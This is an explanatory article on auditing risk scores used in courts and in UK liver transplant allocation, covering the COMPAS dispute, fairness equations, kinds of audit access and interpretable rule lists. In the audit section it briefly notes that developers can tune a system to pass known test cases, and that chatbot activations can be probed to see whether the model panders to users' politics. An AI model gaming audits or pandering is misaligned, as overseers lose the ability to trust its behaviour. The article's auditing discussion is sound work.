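# Open and Auditable AI Models in Criminal Justice and Healthcare Decisions

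## What can be opened, and what each kind of access allows

Courts, prisons and hospitals use statistical models to help decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home, how long a sentence runs, and who gets a donated organ. Some of these models are short points tables that a clerk could fill in by hand, and others are neural networks with billions of learned parameters. A model is open to the extent that anybody can examine its workings. It is auditable if an auditor can check it against a stated standard, though the audit may be done privately under a confidentiality agreement. The usual argument for both is that someone harmed by a score should be able to find out why and get a wrong score corrected.

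Northpointe, the company behind the commercial risk assessment COMPAS, gave reporters the outline of its formula but withheld the specific calculations as proprietary, according to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*. Paul Zilly, a Wisconsin construction worker who had stolen a lawnmower and some tools, first heard of his COMPAS score at his sentencing hearing in February 2013. The score put him at high risk of future violent crime. Under a deal his lawyer had accepted, the prosecutor recommended a year in county jail followed by supervision, but the judge, who had seen the score, rejected the deal and imposed two years in state prison. On appeal, a public defender called the creator of COMPAS, who testified that he had not designed it for sentencing. The judge then cut the term to 18 months, which he thought he would probably have imposed if he had never seen the score.

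Sarah Meredith needs a new liver because of a rare complication of cystic fibrosis. She had spent two years on the UK waiting list when she spoke to BBC News for *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants*. She had found out by accident that a formula, the Transplant Benefit Score, ranked her against other patients. *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, by Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, retells what happened next from a Financial Times investigation. The National Health Service repeatedly told her that she would not understand an explanation. Her own liver doctors knew little about the score, and there was no appeal. Then she found a web calculator built by Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and data scientist, and his team, which showed her how heavily the score favoured older patients.

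The reason is simple once somebody points it out. For each patient the score takes predicted survival with the liver on offer and subtracts predicted survival without it, and the patient with the largest difference gets the offer. But the model looks only five years ahead. Within that window nearly everyone is expected to live about 4.5 years with a transplant. Suppose that, without one, a 30-year-old would live four of the next five years and a 60-year-old two. Their gains come out at 0.5 and 2.5 years, although the younger patient might gain decades over a lifetime. (The scheme does have a defence. The health service points to its aim of preventing deaths on the waiting list, and Narayanan and colleagues accept that it saves more lives than the system it replaced.)

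### Secret, or just hard to follow

Zilly could not see the calculation because a company kept it secret. Meredith faced a public body and a method that outside researchers could reproduce, but she still could not follow it. The Knight Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem* makes the same distinction between technical opacity and the opacity that comes from handing public functions to private vendors. It cites a survey of US federal agencies in which nearly half of 157 uses of AI came from commercial suppliers or partnerships with them. Public-records law often does not cover what those suppliers hold.

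Secrecy and incomprehension need different remedies, because publishing a model ends the secrecy but may not help anyone understand it. The list of factors in the liver score, 21 about the recipient and seven about the donor, is public and prominent. Yet in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint response to the official review of the liver scheme, seven patient organisations complained that the weight given to each variable was unclear. They asked for the calculation to be peer reviewed and presented transparently. Harrison's calculator helped Meredith without explaining how the score works. It let her see what the score did with a case like hers, which may be most of what matters to one patient.

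### What there is to release

"Open" is a loose term. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of US civil rights organisations, addressed this in a 2024 submission to a federal agency, *Coalition Comments to NTIA on Open-Source AI Systems*. It asked that anyone calling a system open also name which components are available and whether outsiders may inspect, reuse or build on them. What an auditor can find depends greatly on which components are available.

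Records of past decisions are the most basic kind of access. An auditor can compare scores with later events and count the mistakes without knowing the formula, as ProPublica did when it tested COMPAS. The formula, if it is short enough to write down, shows which factors count and by how much. Source code shows how a program carries out the calculation, including steps that the program's description omits or gets wrong.

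*Concerning the Responsible Use of AI in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*, an opinion column by computer scientists in Communications of the ACM, says that publishing source code is in general "neither sufficient nor necessary". It calls for an explanation of the system's logic that judges and defendants can understand, and for outsiders to be able to test whether the system performs as its developers claim.

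Access to the training data, the past cases from which a model learns, can reveal problems that reading the code would not. The US Bureau of Prisons uses PATTERN to predict whether a prisoner will reoffend. Its developers used records of rearrest and return to custody, and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights objects that such records reflect racially biased policing more accurately than they reflect anyone's risk of committing a crime. This is a problem with the target variable, the recorded quantity that a model learns to predict, which may differ from what its users care about. The five-year cap in the liver score is the same kind of problem. Narayanan and colleagues observe that public communications about that score focused on the inputs, although the output often matters more for fairness.

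Weights are the numbers a model has learned, and anyone who has them can run, study and alter the model. Documentation ranges from a model card, which briefly describes a model's purpose, data, performance and known limits, to full records of training and testing. It also includes rules of use, such as NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025).

Three labels for models follow from these components, and people often mix them up:

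- An open-source model comes with weights, code and enough information about its data for others to study, change and rebuild it. OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, is an example: the institute published the training data along with the weights and code.
- An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run, whether or not the data and code are public. Meta's Llama 2 belongs here, since Meta released the weights and kept the training data back. (Many writers call it open-source all the same.)
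- An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow the whole calculation. The Public Safety Assessment, which courts in Kentucky, Arizona and elsewhere have used before trial, adds up points for items such as age and past convictions.

Interpretability is separate from publication. A company could keep a ten-line points table secret, and people who download Llama 2 still cannot say why it produced a given sentence. The liver score is partly interpretable. An expert can read the coefficients of its regression models one by one, but 28 variables are too many for a doctor or patient to hold in mind.

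### What an auditor can do with each kind of access

An audit is a structured check of a system against a stated standard, by its maker or by outsiders. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts audits by what the auditor can access. With black-box access, the auditor can only submit inputs and read outputs. White-box access lets the auditor inspect and alter the model's internals, including its weights and its activations (the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer). Outside-the-box access covers training data, source code, documentation and deployment details. Some access falls between black-box and white-box, as when an auditor can see the probabilities behind an answer but not the model's weights or activations.

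| Check | Black-box | White-box | Outside-the-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run test cases and compare the outputs | Yes | Yes | No |
| Try by hand to make the system fail | Yes | Yes | No |
| Use the model's own gradients to search for failures | No | Yes | No |
| Study the internal representations | No | Yes | No |
| Retrain the model slightly to expose hidden abilities | No | Yes | No |
| Examine the training data | No | No | Yes |
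| Review the source code and development method | No | No | Yes |

A gradient (third row) measures how the output would shift with a tiny change in the input, so an auditor can use it to decide which direction to change the input. An auditor who can download a model may still be unable to go further, because the weights alone do not show what the developers trained on or why they chose one target over another (last column).

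Black-box tests can prove that a failure exists but cannot, without further assumptions, prove that none does, because a system can receive far more possible inputs than anyone could try. Casper and colleagues add that a system may pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its internal reasoning stays biased, and that a developer who knows the test can adjust the answers to the test cases without fixing the flaw. To show what access to a model's internals can add, they give the example of an auditor who worries that a chatbot panders to its users' politics. Sample conversations can suggest that it does not, but it would be stronger evidence if no classifier could tell conservative users from liberal ones by reading the model's activations, because the model would then lack the information it needs to pander. An auditor could try the same test with a patient's race.

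Most of this evidence comes from large neural networks, and the tools for reading their activations are imperfect. For a points table or a regression, white-box access probably means only reading the coefficients.

A developer can also give auditors white-box access without publishing the system. It can let them run their analyses through a controlled interface, or host them on site in a secure room, roughly as nuclear plants host international inspectors. A secret system can therefore be audited, but the public then has to trust the auditor's findings.

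Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that every auditor should have at least black-box access, which means being able to query the trained model. Developers can train many different models on the same data, and those models may differ in accuracy and fairness, so an auditor cannot determine from the training data alone how the final model behaves. Knowing the training procedure or the architecture is not enough either. Only access to the trained model yields evidence about the specific system under audit, and querying it is the weakest form of such access. Black-box access also exposes few trade secrets, lets auditors test cases that have not yet arisen, and allows them to reuse the same test after the developer rebuilds the model.

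There is less conflict here than the titles suggest. Casper and colleagues deny that black-box access is enough, and Cen and Alur do not claim that it always is: they grant that it cannot reveal a developer's intentions or give a harmed person an account of the reasoning. The real difference is over how often an auditor needs more. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical test. If a rule says that the rates at which a system selects two groups may differ by at most some margin η, define

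g = |rate for group 1 − rate for group 2| − η

and the system complies when g is zero or less. Estimating two rates takes only queries and a realistic set of test cases. How much else the maker discloses depends on who carries the burden of proof. An auditor who must presume compliance has to find the evidence against it, and the maker does best by handing over little. Reverse the presumption and the maker has a reason to open up.

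The liver score provides evidence for both sides. It absurdly rated patients with cancer as more likely to survive without a transplant than otherwise identical patients without cancer. According to Narayanan and colleagues, this was hard to see in the coefficients because the developers had fitted separate models for the two groups. It took what was essentially a black-box test, running a simulated population of patients through the score, to reveal the problem. But learning why the score disadvantaged the young required outside-the-box knowledge that the developers had counted survival only up to five years because longer follow-up data were not readily available.

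### Counting the errors

Whatever the access, many audits consist mainly of comparing a model's predictions with what happened. The invented counts below describe two groups of 100 people each. A model flagged some of these people as likely to have an outcome such as rearrest or a medical emergency.

| | Had the outcome | Did not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, flagged | 30 | 20 | 50 |
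| Group A, not flagged | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Group B, flagged | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Group B, not flagged | 16 | 64 | 80 |

The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the model flagged. It is 20 of 60 (33 per cent) in group A and 8 of 72 (11 per cent) in group B. The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the model failed to flag. It is 10 of 40 (25 per cent) in group A and 16 of 28 (57 per cent) in group B. Most of the model's errors are therefore false positives in group A and false negatives in group B.

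A model is well calibrated across groups if a given score corresponds to the same real frequency of the outcome in every group. This model meets that standard, since 60 per cent of flagged people and 20 per cent of unflagged people had the outcome in both groups. But its error rates are very unequal, so auditors have to say which standard they are using before calling it fair or unfair.

Calibration is also of limited help to a judge who sees only a label. An article in Communications of the ACM cites an experiment in which mock jurors greatly overestimated the probability that "high risk" stood for. It argues that tools should state how large the risk is and which outcome it refers to.

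### From an open file to a changed decision

Access and arithmetic produce a finding, but four things have to happen for it to help anyone. Somebody has to release the material, somebody capable has to inspect it and show a flaw, somebody has to tie that flaw to the system actually in use, and somebody with the power to change the system has to act. The third step is easy to overlook. Harrison's calculator, for instance, was an outside team's program, so what it showed Meredith was evidence against the official score only to the extent that the calculator matched the official system.

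Zilly got relief within nine months, even though the formula stayed closed, because his appeal led its creator to testify before a judge who could change the sentence. The correction applied only to him. Much more of the liver score was visible, and much earlier. A patient group objected to its five-year cap in 2015, three years before the scheme began. The health service revised the score in 2022, after patients with cancer had rarely received offers through it, but kept the cap.

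A 2025 draft of the official review recommended that the calculation stop using unadjusted age, and that patients get a score calculator and a right of appeal. The liver-disease charity PSC Support welcomed the proposals in its reply, *NLOS*, and noted that changes advisers had already agreed were still not in place after more than five years. Manas (2025) reported in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review committee had finished and that implementation would come next.

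## Finding bias from scores and outcomes: the COMPAS dispute

To check a secret model's predictions, an auditor needs people's scores, the dates they were scored, and a record of what they did afterwards. The auditor picks a cut-off to classify each person as flagged or not flagged, then compares these flags with the outcomes to build an error table for each group. This is less than black-box access, since the auditor cannot submit invented cases and can only study people the agency scored. But it needs no cooperation from the company that sells the model.

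The best-known audit of this kind is ProPublica's study of COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), the software that produced Paul Zilly's score. People booked into jail in Broward County, Florida, answered a questionnaire, and COMPAS turned their answers and criminal records into three scores from 1 to 10, for the risk of reoffending, violent reoffending and missing a court date. Its maker, Northpointe (now equivant), labelled scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The county used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

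ProPublica's article began with two arrests. Brisha Borden, who was 18 and Black, had taken a child's bicycle and scooter with a friend. The two items were worth $80 in total, and COMPAS gave her a risk score of 8. Vernon Prater, who was 41 and white, had shoplifted $86.35 worth of tools and had previously served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery. COMPAS gave him a 3. Two years later, Borden had no new charges, and Prater was serving eight years for stealing electronics from a warehouse. One such pair proves very little, because ProPublica calculated that COMPAS puts two people in the right order of risk about 64 per cent of the time, which leaves many pairs in the wrong order. The reporters had to count results across many cases to show a pattern.

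### How ProPublica built its error table

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, published alongside the article in May 2016, describes the method. The reporters chose Broward partly because Florida has strong open-records laws. At their request, the sheriff's office released the scores of all 18,610 people it had assessed in 2013 and 2014. The reporters discarded scores from parole, probation and other later stages, which left 11,757 people assessed before trial.

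Next, the reporters downloaded about 80,000 criminal records, running to 1 April 2016, from the county clerk's website and matched them to the scores by first name, last name and date of birth. Clerks mistype names and birthdays, so some of the matches were wrong. The reporters checked 400 random cases and found an error rate of 3.75 per cent, give or take 1.8 points. They used jail and prison records to work out how long each person had been free to reoffend.

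They defined reoffending, or recidivism, as a new offence within two years of the score that led to a jail booking, which was fairly close to Northpointe's own usage. They excluded traffic tickets, arrests for missing court, and charges for crimes committed before the score. For the error table, they kept 7,214 people and treated both medium and high scores as a flag because, according to Northpointe's guide for practitioners, supervision agencies take more interest in those scores than in low ones.

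| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, scored low | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, flagged | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, scored low | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, flagged | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Share of flagged people who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had flagged Black defendants almost twice as often as white ones. Among people who did, it had failed to flag white defendants far more often than Black ones. The gap remained when the reporters counted only high scores as a flag, with false positive rates of 16 per cent for Black defendants and 5 per cent for white defendants. The separate score for violent crime had a similar gap (38 per cent for Black defendants and 18 per cent for white defendants). It was also much less reliable, since only 20 per cent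 of the people it flagged had a later violent offence on record.

ProPublica then tested whether differences in age or criminal history could explain the higher scores. It used a regression, a statistical model that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others fixed. With prior crimes, later reoffending, age and sex held fixed, Black defendants were still 45 per cent more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score. This finding is easy to confuse with the error table, but it depends on more assumptions, and later critics challenged it separately.

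### Northpointe's reply

Northpointe rejected the charge of bias, relying on the measure in the last row of the table. Of the people COMPAS flagged, 63 per cent of Black defendants and 59 per cent of white defendants reoffended. A judge could therefore interpret a flag in much the same way for defendants of either race. Statisticians call this property predictive parity. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp also defended COMPAS in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a 2016 rejoinder to ProPublica. They found that calibration held for both races across all ten scores.

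Both replies concern race, but COMPAS did less well by the same standard when ProPublica compared the sexes. About 61 per cent of men with a high score reoffended within two years, compared with about 48 per cent of women, so a high score overstated a woman's risk relative to a man's. Northpointe offered a version of the test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

On race, ProPublica and Northpointe compared different rates and mostly did not dispute each other's counts. ProPublica measured the share of people who did not reoffend that COMPAS had flagged, while Northpointe measured the share of flagged people who did reoffend. In Broward, no revision of COMPAS could have made both rates equal across racial groups unless its predictions were nearly perfect.

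### Why both could be right

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why with one equation:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, p is the share of a group that reoffends, and PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of flagged people who reoffend. The equation follows from these definitions, so it holds for any yes-or-no prediction. Multiplying p by 1 − FNR gives the share of the group that reoffends and is flagged. Multiplying that by (1 − PPV)/PPV gives the share that is flagged but does not reoffend. Dividing by 1 − p, the share that does not reoffend, gives the false positive rate.

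Suppose that PPV is 0.6 and FNR is 0.35 in two groups, but half of one group reoffends and only 40 per cent of the other. With 600 people in each, the counts come out whole:

| | Group with p = 0.5 | Group with p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 300 | 240 |
| Of these, flagged | 195 | 156 |
| People who do not reoffend | 300 | 360 |
| Of these, flagged | 130 | 104 |
| False positive rate | 43% | 29% |

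A flag is right 60 per cent of the time in both groups, and the model misses the same share of reoffenders in both. Yet people who don't reoffend are one and a half times as likely to be flagged in the group on the left. This imbalance can be avoided only if the two groups reoffend at the same rate or the flag is never wrong. In ProPublica's file, the recorded rates were 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants, so Northpointe's tool could not have predictive parity without some imbalance in its errors. Chouldechova notes that Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related result at about the same time, for average scores rather than flags.

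The equation does not fix the size of the imbalance, so a designer has some choice over it. In the example it is 14 points, while in Broward it was 21, partly because COMPAS also missed a much smaller share of Black reoffenders than of white ones. Chouldechova calculated that lowering the Black false positive rate to match the white one, while keeping flags equally reliable, would mean missing about 70 per cent of Black reoffenders instead of 28 per cent. She thought it better, at least in some cases, to let the reliability of a flag differ a little between groups, for instance by setting different cut-offs. Even a small difference in reliability allows a wide range of error rates. But a judge could then no longer interpret a flag the same way for everybody.

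How much the difference in false positive rates matters depends on what happens to people who are flagged. Chouldechova imagined a sentencing rule, cruder than any court uses, that gives flagged people the maximum term and everyone else the minimum. Among people who will not reoffend, the average gap in sentences between the groups is then the difference between the two terms multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. With Broward's rates and terms a year apart, Black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve about two and a half months longer on average than their white counterparts. Where a high score leads to extra support instead of a penalty, a false positive may even be a benefit.

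### A mistake in the Broward file

ProPublica published its data and code, and researchers used them to test dozens of ideas about fairness. The first report of an error in the two-year file came three years later, in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019), which plotted the dates on which people in the file had received their scores. The criminal records stopped on 1 April 2016, so nobody scored after 1 April 2014 could have two full years of follow-up. ProPublica had correctly dropped the people scored after that date who had not reoffended, but had kept those who had, which left 998 extra reoffenders in the file.

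| | ProPublica's file | Corrected file |
|---|---|---|
| People | 7,214 | 6,216 |
| Reoffended within two years | 45.1% | 36.2% |
| False positive rate, Black defendants | 44.8% | 44.8% |
| False positive rate, white defendants | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| Flagged people who reoffended, Black | 63% | 55% |
| Flagged people who reoffended, white | 59% | 49% |

Correcting the mistake does not change the false positive rates, because they count only people who did not reoffend, and the mistake added none of those. The false negative rates barely change, because COMPAS had flagged the extra reoffenders about as often as the others. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds. Northpointe's preferred figures look worse after the correction. Nearly half of all flagged people had not reoffended within two years, and the gap between the races on that measure grew from four points to six. Northpointe had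 used ProPublica's file for its reply without noticing the problem, and Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp had not noticed it either.

Researchers can analyse such data without a two-year cut-off. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025) analysed the time until rearrest for 8,690 Broward defendants. Of these, 2,410 were rearrested, and the analysis counted the other 6,280 as not rearrested by the time the records ended, however long that was.

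### Working out the formula from the scores

An error table doesn't show how a model calculates its scores. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tried to recover part of the calculation from the scores. They started from Northpointe's guide for practitioners, which gives the violence score as a weighted sum of current age, age at first arrest, and three subscales covering history of violence, work and education, and past failures to comply with the courts. The guide leaves out the weights but shows that only the two age terms can lower a score.

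That was enough to estimate how age alone affects the score. At any given age, the lowest scores should belong to people with a first arrest, no earlier record and nothing else that would raise their score. In a plot of everyone's raw score (the number before COMPAS converts it to the 1-to-10 scale) against age, the bottom edge of the points should therefore show what age contributes on its own. If the published formula were accurate, the edge would be a straight line.

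The raw violence score fell with age along a curve, by about 0.2 for each extra year up to the age of 22, by 0.07 a year from there to about 35, and by less and less after that. Rudin and her colleagues fitted this curve to only 92 people, whose scores showed no visible contribution from anything except age. They had to assume that these people also had the lowest possible values on the questions the researchers could not see. The assumption is plausible because the lower edge of the scores, plotted against age, is smooth, but only the company that makes COMPAS could confirm it.

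The shape of the age curve matters to the argument about race because Black defendants in Broward were younger than white defendants, with a median age of 27 against 33. A regression that models the effect of age wrongly can attribute some of that effect to race. Rudin and colleagues say that ProPublica made this mistake by assuming that the effect of age is linear. ProPublica's published table sorts age into three bands, so the objection does not quite fit, though treating everyone from 25 to 45 as the same age is also crude. Rudin and colleagues subtracted their age curve from each score and had several machine-learning methods predict the remainder, with and without race as an input. For the general score, including race reduced the best method's typical error only from 0.520 to 0.506. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

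They also tried the most transparent model they could think of, which predicts an arrest only for people aged 24 or under. Its false positive rate was about 10 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants, and its false negative rate was about 10 points higher for white defendants. Age alone reproduces perhaps half of the gap that ProPublica found.

This is a good case against saying that race itself drives the scores. The same objection applies to Chouldechova's paper. She found that Black defendants who did not reoffend had 1.72 times the odds of a flag after adjusting for age and record, but her adjustment also used a straight line for age. Rudin and her colleagues also reject the error table, because they say ProPublica accepted age and criminal history as legitimate reasons for a higher score by running the regression. That seems too strong. A young man wrongly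 flagged because of his age is still harmed, and the table counts people like him correctly whatever the cause of the error.

Rudin and her colleagues object more broadly that everyone was arguing about fairness without knowing what the model did. People can usefully argue about whether it is fair to score a defendant on age when they can see exactly what the age rule does. But ProPublica had to guess at the form of the COMPAS calculation, other researchers built on that guess, and a mistake in the company's own guide could go unnoticed for years. They therefore put transparency ahead of any statistical test of fairness, and add that short, readable models predict reoffending about as well as COMPAS.

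Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza replied for Northpointe. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) quotes and answers their main points. Jackson and Mendoza called the formula in the guide an informal description for practitioners, who they said had no need to know how the company transformed its variables. Rudin and her colleagues replied that it was an equation, and that a reporter or a court official would read it as one. Jackson and Mendoza seem to concede the central factual point, since their reply suggests that COMPAS may transform age before adding it in.

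The company also objected, more convincingly, that the reconstruction used charges, whereas COMPAS counts arrests. When the researchers redid the analysis with arrests, a clearer link between the scores and criminal history began to appear, which weakens their earlier suggestion that COMPAS makes little use of it. Errors like this are roughly what one would expect when outsiders infer a formula from incomplete records. The researchers got the age curve approximately right but used the wrong measure of criminal history, and they learned of the mistake only when the company responded.

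Jackson and Mendoza also said that every agency using COMPAS already has full access to its variables, logic and scoring. The people it scores do not have that access, as a defendant's challenge in Loomis v. Wisconsin had shown.

### What outcome records leave open

Even perfect data on scores and outcomes would not show which inputs produced the scores. ProPublica reported that COMPAS draws on 137 questions, and many later writers took this to mean that all 137 are used in the prediction. equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, a reply to a 2018 study that had made the same assumption, states that most of them assess a person's needs and are not used in the risk score. Rudin and her colleagues put the number used for the violence score at 26 or fewer. Some of the 137 questions look like measures of poverty, such as one about how hard it is to find a job that pays above the minimum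 wage. A model that relied on answers like that could produce error tables very similar to those of a model that relied on past convictions, though many people would object only to the first.

The records also cannot show whether staff entered the inputs correctly. Rudin and her colleagues found a man with 40 prior charges, including attempted armed robbery and battery on a police officer, whose violence score was 1, the lowest possible. They listed 19 people with serious records and low scores. Under the published formula, a long record can only raise a score, so they suspected missing or mistyped data. They could not tell without the complete formula and the completed questionnaires. Even if staff get only 1 per cent of entries wrong at random, about three in four 137-item questionnaires will contain at least one mistake, as will nearly a quarter of sets of 26 items.

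Glenn Rodríguez found such a mistake on his form after a parole board had turned him down. Finding it did not help him, because he could not show that the wrong answer had changed his score. He needed the formula, or at least someone willing to rerun it with the right answer. Publishing a formula does not prevent data-entry errors. In San Francisco, staff using a much simpler scoring system entered a far shorter criminal history than a defendant actually had, and he killed a bystander after his release.

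A harder problem is that the outcome column records arrests, not crimes. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19 per cent of property crimes in 2015. Some of the people ProPublica counted as false positives had probably reoffended without being caught. If police catch one group's offenders more often than another's, both sides' figures are inaccurate, and so are the reoffending rates in Chouldechova's equation.

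Using arrests to measure reoffending can bias comparisons between Black and white defendants in either direction. For drug and traffic offences, where officers choose whom to stop, there is ample evidence that minorities run a higher risk of arrest. Many researchers therefore prefer to test risk scores against violent crime, where police have less discretion. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) examines whether arrests are a reliable measure of violent crime. It uses about 3.5 million violent incidents known to police in 16 US states between 2007 and 2016, each with a single offender and a single victim. Within a state, Black and white offenders were arrested at similar rates for murder and rape. For robbery and assault, white offenders were generally arrested more often, largely because police forces that dealt with a larger share of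 Black offenders made fewer arrests per crime. For those offences, arrest records would understate reoffending by Black defendants relative to white ones. Florida was not among the 16 states, so these findings do not necessarily apply to Broward.

Policing also affects the inputs, because past arrests raise a score. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) gives an invented example in which 3 per cent of each of two groups will go on to commit violence, and a model uses ten risk factors to flag people as high risk. Because one group is policed more heavily, more of its members who will not commit violence have those risk factors on file. As a result, only 11 per cent of the flags in that group are correct, compared with more than half in the lightly policed group.

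An auditor can at least test whether a score tracks something it should not. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) compares how well a model predicts an acceptable proxy for the real target, such as rearrest, with how well it predicts a forbidden target, such as race. The model fails unless it can be shown to predict the acceptable proxy better. The test requires neither the model's formula nor a record of undetected crime. Without that record, though, a score can easily pass while predicting whom the police will arrest rather than who will offend.

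## Models simple enough to read

Outsiders had to guess at the COMPAS calculation because the company kept it secret. Cynthia Rudin, the Duke University computer scientist who led one of the reconstructions, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that courts and hospitals should make such guesswork unnecessary by using models that people can read. Her term "black box" covers both secret models and ones too complicated to follow. Judging by its documentation, COMPAS is secret but not especially complicated.

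Rudin's main target is the common practice of keeping a complicated model and adding an explanation to it.

### The trouble with added explanations

An explanation of this sort is usually a second, simpler model that imitates the outputs of the first. If the imitation were perfect, nobody would need the original, so in practice it must go wrong for some people. An imitation that agrees with the original 90 per cent of the time gives one person in ten a false account of their score, and those people have no way of telling. (An auditor who wants the general pattern across thousands of cases can live with this more easily than a defendant can.)

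An imitation can also match the original model's outputs while using different variables. Suppose a model predicts rearrest from only age and criminal record, both of which are correlated with race. A second model that used race could reproduce many of the predictions. A defendant might then hear that he scored high because he is Black, although the original model did not use race. Rudin thinks ProPublica made roughly this mistake with its regression.

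For images, the explanation is often a saliency map, which highlights the parts of a picture that most affected the output but does not show how the network used them. Rudin gives an example with one photograph of a dog, in which the map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map for "transverse flute".

Rudin adds that a judge can see what a readable model leaves out. COMPAS does not take into account how serious the current offence is, and judges are supposed to allow for that themselves, but Rudin suspects that many of them don't know this. A short table of the model's factors would make the omission obvious.

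### How a computer writes a short rule list

A model that looks like a rule of thumb can still come from a demanding computation. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, describe CORELS, a program that Rudin helped to design. From ProPublica's Broward County file it produced a list that predicts a new offence within two years for anyone who fits one of these descriptions:

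- a man aged 18 to 20
- a person aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- a person of any age with more than three prior offences

For everyone else it predicts no new offence, and that is the whole model.

CORELS looks for the list with the lowest value of

share of people misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of an extra rule. In the main Broward tests λ was 0.005, so a rule had to cut the error rate by at least half a percentage point to earn its place. That is about 31 people in a training set of some 6,200.

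CORELS had about 122 conditions to choose from, and there are nearly 1.8 million ways to pick three of them in order. To avoid trying them all, it builds each list one rule at a time. Later rules cannot correct the opening rules' misclassifications, so the program can calculate a limit on how good any list with that opening could be. If that limit is worse than the best complete list found so far, it discards every list with that opening. Once it has examined or ruled out every possibility, it can certify that no list built from those conditions would do better on the training data. The search took under a minute for Broward.

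The certificate doesn't cover new data. Angelino and colleagues ran the program ten times, leaving out a different tenth of the records each time. Most runs gave a list much like the one above, with slightly different age bands, but about three in ten added a rule for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three priors. A 24-year-old with two priors would get opposite predictions from the two versions.

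### A points table and an invented defendant

Points tables are much older than machine learning, and a readable model can still be objectionable. A 1928 model by the criminologist Ernest Burgess gave parolees points for being a "ne'er do well" or a recent immigrant.

Computers can now choose the points. A program called RiskSLIM searches for whole numbers between −10 and 10 that fit the data well, with a penalty for every factor it uses. One of its tables predicts arrest within three years of release from five items about age and past arrests. It turns the total into a probability:

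risk = 1 / (1 + e^(1 − score))

Someone released at 45 with no prior arrests scores −1, which means a 12 per cent risk. A score of 1 means a 50 per cent risk, and the maximum score of 4 means a 95 per cent risk.

The pretrial Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses nine factors and gives three separate results. Its developers built it from about 750,000 cases from roughly 300 jurisdictions and tested it on another 500,000. *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, gives the full list of points.

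Suppose police arrest a 21-year-old for shoplifting. He has another charge pending and one misdemeanour conviction, and he missed a court date last year. He has no felony or violent convictions and has never been sentenced to jail or prison.

| Factor | Missing court | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | not used | 2 | not used |
| Another charge pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
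| Prior conviction (misdemeanour) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One missed court date in the past two years | 2 | 1 | not used |
| Total points | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Result | 4 on a scale of 1 to 6 | 5 on a scale of 1 to 6 | no violence flag |

Suppose a court had dismissed the pending charge and nobody had updated the database. Removing the charge lowers his points for a new arrest from 7 to 4, and his score on the six-point scale from 5 to 3. His points for missing court fall from 4 to 3, but that score stays at 4 because three and four points convert to the same result. His lawyer could work this out during the hearing. Glenn Rodríguez, who found a mistake on his COMPAS form, could not recalculate his score.

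For official scoring, Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (2022) forbids staff to calculate the PSA by hand, because people make arithmetic mistakes. It also requires every report to list the person's result on all nine factors.

### How much accuracy a short model gives up

Rudin proposes banning black-box models from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require sellers to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. The effect of either rule would depend on how often simple models perform as well as black boxes.

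On the Broward records, Angelino and colleagues found that the CORELS lists were right for 66.5 per cent of people and COMPAS for 66.0 per cent, a difference well within the variation between runs. Both figures come from a file that includes too many reoffenders, so the exact levels deserve some caution, but both models were tested on the same people. The CORELS lists also had racial gaps in their error rates similar to those of COMPAS. The lists use little besides age and criminal record, and Black defendants in the file were younger on average and had more recorded offences, 4.4 against 2.6 for white defendants.

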